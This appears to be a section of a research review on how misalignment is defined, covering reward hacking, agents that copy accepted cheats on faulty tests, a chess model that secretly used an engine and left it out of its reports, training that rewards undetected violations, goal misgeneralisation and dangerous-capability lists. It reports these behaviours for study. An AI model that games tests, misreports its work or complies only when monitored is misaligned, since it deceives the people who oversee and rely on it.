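
### When breaking a rule earns more reward

A developer who knows about a shortcut can forbid it and penalise violations, but a monitor is unlikely to catch them all. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training can favour breaking a safety rule if doing so brings more expected reward than keeping it, even after penalties.

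This condition is easy to write as an inequality. Suppose completing the task earns a reward $T$. The agent succeeds with probability $p_k$ if it keeps the rule and $p_b$ if it breaks it. The monitor notices a violation with probability $d$, and the penalty is $F$. Breaking the rule pays when

$$(p_b - p_k)\,T > dF$$

The left side is the extra task reward from breaking the rule, and the right side is the expected penalty. The table uses invented numbers. The task reward is 10, the penalty is 20, and an agent that breaks the rule has a 90% chance of success.

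| Situation | Expected reward for keeping the rule | Expected reward for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of success within the rule; monitor notices 20% of violations | 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Same task; monitor notices 30% | 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Same task; monitor notices 10% | 4 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Task impossible within the rule; monitor notices 30% | 0 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Same impossible task, with 4 points for honestly reporting that it can't be done | 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 |

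Raising the monitor's detection rate from 20% to 30% is enough to make honesty earn more reward on average than violations on the original task. Baum worries that this won't last, because further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. If the detection rate fell from 30% to 10%, violations would earn more on average than they did at the start. More training would then make the system less safe, even though the task, the rule and the penalty had not changed.

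Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a monitor could detect some reward hacks but not others. When the researchers penalised only the hacks it detected, the models ended up using the undetected ones at a high rate.

Baum also describes what such training may teach a system about rules in general. A system could treat a safety rule as evidence of what the developers care about, which would help it behave well in situations the rule doesn't mention. But if training rewards breaking rules, it favours treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. The system could then explain a safety rule correctly when asked and still ignore it in the middle of a task.

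Baum and four co-authors had made a broader version of the argument a month earlier, in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026). They argue that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against other gains. Their example is an email agent that must keep its client's messages confidential while negotiating a deal. A person who accepts the norm doesn't regard closing the deal as any reason to disclose a message. A reward can only penalise disclosure, and a valuable enough deal outweighs any fixed penalty.

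They compare an agent that always keeps the messages private with one that does so only when a monitor would notice a breach. In training runs where the monitor would notice, the two agents behave identically and earn the same reward. In scored runs where the monitor would miss a breach, the second agent may close a deal that the first can't, and so earn more reward. Developers don't score ordinary use, so it provides no training signal. The researchers call the strength of the reward for success "goal pressure", and argue that reducing it would make violations rarer. The bottom row of the table is an example of lower goal pressure, since the agent there earns some reward for honestly reporting failure.

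If this is right, defining misalignment by its cause might not lead a developer to a mistaken score, because the fault would lie in training by reward itself. For the most serious norms, Baum and colleagues recommend making violations unavailable to the system, for example by withholding access. This changes the system's affordances but leaves the cause in place.

Their argument is about what training favours, and they don't claim that every trained model complies only when watched. They concede that training on demonstrations doesn't penalise violations, and developers use demonstrations as well as rewards. They also argue that behavioural tests can't show that a model complies when unobserved, because a model that seems to do so may have recognised the test. That may be true, but it also means that good behaviour could never count as evidence against their view.

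### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the rewarded task

Reward hacking on one task may lead models to misbehave on others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises a late 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments became "emergently misaligned". The term describes bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. In the study, models that discovered hacks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

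This is probably the best evidence for defining misalignment by its cause. A list of behaviours would record cheating on a coding test and misconduct elsewhere as separate problems, but the study traces both to the same training. This link also gives developers a reason to care about hacks that look trivial.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the effect outside a company's production training and found it to some extent. They published their code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can check the result.

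Emergent misalignment may be harder to remove than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide it behind contextual triggers, so that a model seems to have recovered until the right context comes up. *Steering RL Training* tests various interventions on models trained in an environment with a loophole, and counts an intervention as successful if it brings hacking down to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. This is a demanding test of whether the hacking has gone, but a model with hidden triggers might still pass.

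### Cheating that starts after training

Under the MIT Repository's definition of misaligned AI, humans introduce the fault "during design and development". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which models began to cheat without further training.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Under the instructions, agents could not give test inputs special treatment, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

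Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each member's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 cases when single agents received that sentence, and in 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

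Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but after acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

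Cheating carried over only partly to new problems, and seems to have depended mostly on what the agents could see at the time. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

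Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. The accepted label may act as permission, which would fit how often the agents cited it in their written reasoning. Or the record may give the agents a working method they hadn't thought of, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

Vaid changed the situation but not the model's policy, so the model's readiness to copy an accepted cheat was already in its weights. Differences between models also suggest that training matters. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

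A defender of the definition by cause could therefore say that training left these models susceptible and the shared record only exposed it. That's reasonable, but the definition then loses much of its practical advantage. Testing the models one at a time would have suggested that gpt-5.6-luna rarely cheats. The remedies Vaid proposes, such as accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, also apply at deployment. Whoever runs the team of agents chooses the acceptance rule, and may have had no part in training the model.

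Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments show how readily these models copy a cheat, but not how often a team of agents would come across one in ordinary work.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

People also use "reward hacking" for a system that is trying to get a high reward, which is a claim about its motives. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meinke (2026) separates reward hacking from reward-seeking and treats each as possible without the other. Meinke keeps the usual definition of reward hacking, which concerns only what a model does. A model is reward-seeking if it actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer.

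| | Reward-hacking | Not reward-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model sees that it could write the tests' expected answers into its program, concludes that this would earn more, and does it | A model sees the same opportunity but expects a grader to catch it, so it solves the task properly |
| **Not reward-seeking** | The boat circles the lagoon with no concept of reward | A model solves the task as intended and never considers the reward |

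A definition based on reward hacking doesn't count the model at the top right as misaligned, because it has done nothing its designers didn't intend. Yet Meinke expects it to misbehave as soon as it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke cites the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. Training had surely never rewarded that attack, so on Meinke's account it came from a general pursuit of reward. This is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to the boat race, where training rewarded the behaviour that people objected to.

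Meinke thinks current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but the evidence is mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested this by taking versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and using invented documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. They then tracked how the model's preference between the two changed across the stages. A LessWrong user, vigji (2026), repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect. That was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

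### The chess test

Describing a behaviour as unintended assumes that the designers' intentions were clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested this assumption by repeating another user's chess experiment with OpenAI's Astra model. Hoang told the model that it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against a strong opponent, and that only a win would score. The model could also use Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, on the same computer. It used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output.

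Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, and so added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Engine use fell to 0 of 5 attempts, and the model lost every game. Hoang then looked for the smallest change that worked, testing 41 versions of the prompt three times each and the five most promising another ten times. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 in 10, and a linked file containing only the words "Your own knowledge." reduced it to 3 in 10.

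Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish a model that fails to infer an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. The samples are small and cover one model and one game, but the fall from 20 of 20 is far too large to be chance. The fall weakens the claim that Astra understood the restriction and defied it, but doesn't explain why Astra left the engine out of all 20 reports, although an omission is weaker evidence of bad faith than a lie.

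*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a larger study, points to the same conclusion. When a test contradicted the written instructions, five of seven models cheated in 88% of the relevant runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating which took priority, no agent cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent reported the conflict. But the original instructions already contained a prohibition, and some of the models' reasoning explained it away as a rule for "the normal case". The two Claude models followed the written specification without the extra sentence, so the instructions were at least clear enough to follow.

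Models that cheat don't necessarily hide it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on tasks where passing every test meant breaking the written rules. It estimates that roughly half of the agents that cheated still told the user about the faulty test. These agents did not follow their instructions, but it would be odd to describe them as scheming.

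The formal definitions apply even if the model thought the prompt allowed it to use Stockfish. A win with Stockfish gets full marks, but the score does not measure how well the model plays, as it was meant to. Hoang's distinction matters to anyone who treats reward hacking as evidence of bad intentions. It also affects the remedy, since an ambiguous instruction is much easier to fix than a bad disposition.

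In a reply to Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that people who rely on AI need to know in advance that it will do what they mean. Hoang could try different wordings because the failure was already known and losing a game of chess does no harm. A developer hoping to remove the cause before any harm occurs would have to find the right wording without having seen the failure.

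## Misalignment defined by its cause: goal misgeneralisation

Correcting the reward doesn't always correct the behaviour. Suppose the shop's owner abolishes commission and pays a new assistant only for warranties that customers benefit from. The assistant trains at a branch for refurbished laptops, where every customer would benefit. The assistant therefore earns the same pay there by following the rule "sell a warranty to anyone who would benefit" or the rule "sell a warranty to everyone". The owner can't tell which rule the assistant learned until the assistant moves to the main branch, where 30 customers in 100 would benefit. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the assistant still skilfully sells warranties to everyone there.

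*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for agents trained on a reward $R$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, after training, an agent faces situations that differ from those it trained in (a distribution shift) and earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, $R'$.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this into symbols. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the training situations, $\mathcal{E}'$ for the new ones, $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$. Then

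$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad \text{but} \quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In training, the agent's behaviour fits both goals. Afterwards it fits only the unintended one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to all learning systems and adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This means that developers could tune it to do the task much more quickly than they could train a system from scratch.

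### Why training can't settle which goal a system learned

Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by adding up the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 for yes, 0 for no), each multiplied by a weight. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes high costs, stops and night flights. The assistant has learned the weights 1, −5 and 2, so it correctly penalises stops but favours expensive flights and night flights.

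The table shows one of Alice's training choices and an invented new trip.

| Available flights | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Training:** cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 (best) | 9 (best) |
| **Training:** cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| **Training:** cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| **New trip:** cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 (best) | 4 |
| **New trip:** cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 (best) |

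In training, both sets of weights pick the flight Alice picked, so both get full marks. On the new trip, the assistant books the expensive night flight when a cheap daytime one is available. Alice made no mistakes in her choices, but she never had to choose between two non-stop flights, which would have shown what she thinks about cost and night flying.

More varied examples would rule out more of the wrong weights, but a finite set of examples usually fits several goals. The one a system learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts with, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often.

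One experiment shows that an agent can learn to pursue something because it often led to reward in training. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and earned reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

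### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

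An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it often, because the coin sometimes lies in its path. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. A developer who saw only the 59.13% figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin but often failing to reach it. Shah and colleagues ran a better check by making the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

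The fix required surprisingly little change to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and that more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. It didn't need to see every position because training included enough cases in which running to the end failed.

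But there is no reason to expect the same threshold in other environments. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the top right corner and then in a gradually larger region around it. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Reward hacking and loss of competence

*Outer vs inner misalignment* describes three ways to distinguish outer from inner misalignment. It classifies a trained system's behaviour in a new environment by whether the behaviour is competent and how it scores on the original reward.

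| Outcome | Skill | Score on the original reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Kept | High | The agent fetches the coin wherever it lies |
| Reward hacking | Kept | High | The boat circles the lagoon, collecting points |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Kept | Low | The agent runs past the coin |
| Loss of competence | Lost | Low | The agent dies in the lava |

If a developer can still calculate the reward after release, a fall in reward will reveal goal misgeneralisation, but reward hacking will look like success because the reward stays high.

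An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skills. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a bad order, the agent followed it and lost points at one sphere after another, although it could observe its own score. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent was not designed to show the fault.

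Making a system more competent can backfire if it has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then estimating how good they are. Better predictions would make the system more competent, but if its estimates of what is good were biased, that competence would help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

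It can be hard to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. An agent that has only seen coins beside a wall may not have learned to recognise them elsewhere, which seems like a missing skill. Shah and colleagues added their quick-tuning condition for such cases, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that CoinRun meets it. ACE, a method from Armstrong and colleagues' company, let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. It produced two guesses about what had been rewarded, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This counts as quick tuning, but the method is proprietary and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

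The overlap is harder to remove in planning systems. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that to judge whether a target is worth pursuing, a system has to work out whether it can reach it, which depends on the system's capabilities. Misjudging this could produce either failure.

### If the reward never covered the situation, was it correct?

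In CoinRun, a program awards the agent 10 points for reaching the coin, wherever it lies. This rule makes it easy to say that the reward was right and the agent's goal was wrong. That judgement is harder to make in cases without such a rule.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects. The training reward was consistent with both goals, and the designers may never have considered which one they wanted.

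Human feedback can also make it unclear whether a failure is goal misgeneralisation or reward hacking. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that is rewarded in training when programmers approve its code by clicking "merge". The programmers judge well, and the system writes useful code. Later it steals money and bribes people to click "merge" on worthless code. Two descriptions of the reward fit everything that happened in training. If the reward was for code that a programmer judges useful, the system is now failing to earn it, so this is goal misgeneralisation. If the reward was for any click on "merge", the system is still earning plenty of it, so this is reward hacking.

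InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, possibly because of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had mostly trained on harmless questions, where an informative answer was always good. But the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the advice on theft. If so, the behaviour came from faulty feedback rather than goal misgeneralisation.

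Some writers conclude that the distinction should be dropped. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to carry over to deployment is a fault in the objective. (Many researchers call faults in the reward "outer" and faults in what the system learned from it "inner".) On this view, the specification consists of the reward and the training situations together, and CoinRun's designers specified the wrong thing. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* makes the weaker claim that people should first decide what they expect the reward to cover and what they expect training to supply. For example, we expect a general-purpose system's reward to rule out kidnapping, but we wouldn't normally write that into the reward for a narrow system.

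Taxonomies also differ on where particular behaviours belong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives tampering its own category. The first paper also points out that a developer may write a flawed reward and the system may then generalise badly from it, so both faults can occur in one system.

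The distinction between reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation is easiest to defend when it rests on the feedback that a system actually received. Training repeatedly rewarded the behaviour that people objected to in the boat race, but never did so in CoinRun. A developer can check this without guessing what the reward would have been in situations that never came up, and the answer affects the remedy. The developer should correct the scoring if the feedback was wrong, but needs new training situations if the feedback was right and the situations were too alike. For InstructGPT, this is hard to check only because nobody seems to know how raters scored responses to harmful questions.

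*AI Deception* (2025), a large survey, ranks the two faults on a three-level "deception ladder". Imitation of deceptive training data is at the bottom, a misspecified reward is in the middle and goal misgeneralisation is at the top. Deception becomes riskier and more sophisticated with each level. In the survey's analogy, a reward-hacking student copies homework to get a good grade, while a student with goal misgeneralisation has adopted "getting an A+" as a personal goal and cheats in the final exam.

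The ladder is a plausible account of how deception might become more strategic, because a goal that persists across situations gives a system a reason to plan. However, it works poorly as a ranking of causes. The CoinRun agent has a misgeneralised goal and deceives nobody, while a model that rigs its programming tests is hacking its reward and may well mislead its users. The student who wants an A+ is also an odd example, because the grade is what the school awards. Elsewhere the survey says that "objective misgeneralization" arises when models exploit poorly specified objectives, and gives reward hacking as a possible source, so it does not keep the top and middle levels separate.

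### Goal misgeneralisation in language models

Language models can show a similar fault without any reinforcement learning on the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns, then works out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

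Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into four-option questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning, always placing the correct answer at option A. They rewarded only correct answers, but a model could get these by doing the maths or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

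Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled answers but 26%, roughly what guessing would achieve, after training with the correct answer always at A. Its share of A answers was 33% in the first case and 99% in the second. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy under the same rewards, so the data alone did not determine the result. All the models were small by 2026 standards, and the experiment can't show how a leading model would respond.

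Some models still did the maths correctly but chose A anyway. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong in 66% of cases. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this in only 19%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both figures are well above the rate after ordinary training, which is good evidence that the model could still do the maths.

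The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects and was hard to remove. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, several models recovered on maths, but a developer who checked only maths could have missed that the habit persisted elsewhere. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions, at least as often as before the extra training.

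Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced an even sharper split. They taught a small model to imitate two characters. One answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", and the other does the opposite. The questions themselves are identical. The model can then be described as a mixture,

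$$\pi_w(y|x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$$

where $\pi_i(y|x)$ is the probability that character $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is how often the model plays that character. Each weight started at about a half.

Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On the same questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training had raised the weight of the character that did well on A, and that character refuses B. Another version of the experiment used years as labels. Training on tasks labelled 2025 left the model underperforming on those labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027, so a developer who kept retraining would have stayed a year behind.

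The researchers planted these characters, and they say natural failures may look quite different. But the experiment shows that training can improve a model on the training tasks while making it useless on others, even though the model loses no skill.

Some other work on language models uses the term more loosely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment together as unintended generalisation. Emergent misalignment often begins with training on harmful advice or reward hacking. Those cases don't count as goal misgeneralisation under the stricter definition, because the training signal is itself bad.

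### Training methods meant to prevent it

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so it may not correct a wrong goal that shows up in only a small share of training situations. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 of 100 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner scores 0.99 on average, and learning to go to the cheese instead would add only 0.01.

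Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing the mazes by regret instead. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible score in a given maze:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the maze and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in it. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in 99 mazes and 1 in the remaining maze. A second program looks for mazes with high regret, so it will keep sending the mouse back to that maze until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

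Two proven results apply to training that comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of its target. When training aims for the highest average reward, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still come within $\varepsilon$ of the target if at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training levels distinguishes that goal from the intended one. When training aims for the lowest worst-case regret, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the target must also score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels it meets later.

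In experiments with three maze games, agents given ordinary training learned the right goal only if it required different behaviour from the unintended goal in about 10% of levels in two games and about 1% in the third. When the task was to find cheese that usually lay in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods pursued the right goal even when the two goals differed in only 1% of levels. These methods were less reliable in a game with keys and chests, where one did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was inaccurate.

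The guarantee is strong, but it assumes that developers can train in the revealing situations and that the reward is reliable there. The method therefore addresses goal misgeneralisation by assuming that reward hacking doesn't occur. It is also limited to the available levels, and no developer has a simulator that contains every situation a language model might encounter.

For language models, researchers mostly try to influence how what a model learns in training generalises, with no comparable guarantee. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on some values also produces behaviour that reflects others. It cites a method of training a model on invented documents about models following a set of principles, which is meant to make what the model learns about one principle extend to the rest.

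The wording of training prompts also matters. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests whether training models to admit their errors makes them more willing to reveal hidden objectives. Training prompts that told the model to admit factual errors weakened that effect. Prompts that asked it to adopt a broadly honest character strengthened the effect, but only in two of four tasks, which is a weak basis for a safety method. One explanation is that a specific instruction already accounts for the model's admissions, so the model has less to learn from the training.

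*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews methods that reward each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can assess each step separately. It does not show that the methods would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long task in which every step looks sensible.

### How far "goal" can be taken

Explaining behaviour by goals can easily become circular, as when an agent is said to run right because its goal is to go right, and the only evidence for that goal is that it runs right. Shah and colleagues limit this problem by making a weaker claim. They define behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants to achieve it. They also look for a task that isn't trivial. "Choose option A" hardly meets that standard, so it may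 be more accurate to say that Mishra and colleagues' models learned a habit rather than a goal.

Attributing a goal to an agent explains something when the goal predicts behaviour that wasn't used to infer it. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. They made the wall passable, so that an agent seeking the wall should stop there. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal" described only the part that chose actions.

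They also tested a formal measure that compares how probable the behaviour would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system were reacting to its surroundings in fixed ways. In a small grid world, the measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered after an unfamiliar start. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

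Researchers could avoid this circularity by looking inside the system to find its goal first, then predicting its behaviour from that goal. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes defining a goal as an internal representation of an outcome that closely tracks how much the system values that outcome. On this definition, a system without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, and the post acknowledges that nobody knew whether GPT-3 valued conversational outcomes at all.

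For current language models, it seems fair to say that a model acts as if it had a certain goal across the situations tested. A claim about what it will pursue in every situation needs much more evidence. CSIS notes that studies have not shown lasting malign objectives in deployed frontier models, although models have taken harmful actions in staged tests.

### Who introduces a goal that nobody chose?

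The MIT Repository includes goal misgeneralisation among the causes that humans may introduce "during design and development". This is literally true of CoinRun, where the researchers put every coin at the end of the level to see what would happen. Developers don't normally cause goal misgeneralisation on purpose. As *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* observes, AI systems acquire most of their properties without explicit human design or intent. In the shop example, the owner chose the laptop branch but never told the assistant to sell warranties to everyone.

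Whether that makes the owner responsible depends on what the owner could have foreseen. Moving a few coins is an obvious precaution. Shah and colleagues also imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life and learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that she likes to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking tables when she would prefer a video call. The training examples all came from before the pandemic, but they also shared countless other features that nobody would think to list, so it would be harsh to blame the developers for missing this one.

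Goal misgeneralisation can also occur while an agent is still learning. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It learned continuously, with no separate development stage. While it was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more points, so nothing in its experience showed the difference between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Its own progress then put it in a new situation. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint.

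These cases are hard to place in Slattery and colleagues' classification by cause, because two coders could classify the same fault differently. In CoinRun, a coder who focused on the choice of training levels would record the cause as human, unintentional and pre-deployment. A coder who focused on the agent running past the coin could record it as AI, intentional and post-deployment, since the agent was pursuing a goal.

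IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* (2025) lists "applying learned goals inappropriately to new or unforeseen situations" as one of several misaligned actions. This wording covers the coin, restaurant and tree examples without implying that anyone gave the AI its goal. It also leaves out the training situations, which developers can change most easily.

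## Whether dangerous capabilities belong in the definition

The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal but was harmless because it could only run and jump in a video game. A system with an equally mistaken goal would be far more worrying if it could break into computers. Some writers therefore count a system's capabilities as part of the risk from misaligned AI. Others list capability and propensity as separate sources of risk and treat misalignment as a propensity.

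Opinions differ on whether a system that could deceive people, but never has, belongs in the same category as one that does, though hardly anyone claims that having an ability is itself misconduct.

### Where the list of dangerous capabilities comes from

Many later lists draw on a table of nine abilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The right-hand column below gives the closest match for each ability among the capabilities in the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

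| Shevlane and colleagues' list | What it could include | Nearest capability in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, or planting subtle bugs | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Deception | Telling believable lies, predicting their effect and keeping track of what to withhold | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping people's beliefs, or getting them to act unethically | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
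| Political strategy | Planning how to gain and use political influence | Forecasting or strategising (politics has no entry) |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of weapons or helping to build new ones | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles | Long-horizon planning |
| AI development | Building dangerous AI systems or adapting existing ones | Automating AI research and development |
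| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and real use apart; knowing who trained it | Self-reasoning, including knowing whether it is under evaluation |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its local environment, earning money and running other AI systems | Self-replication |

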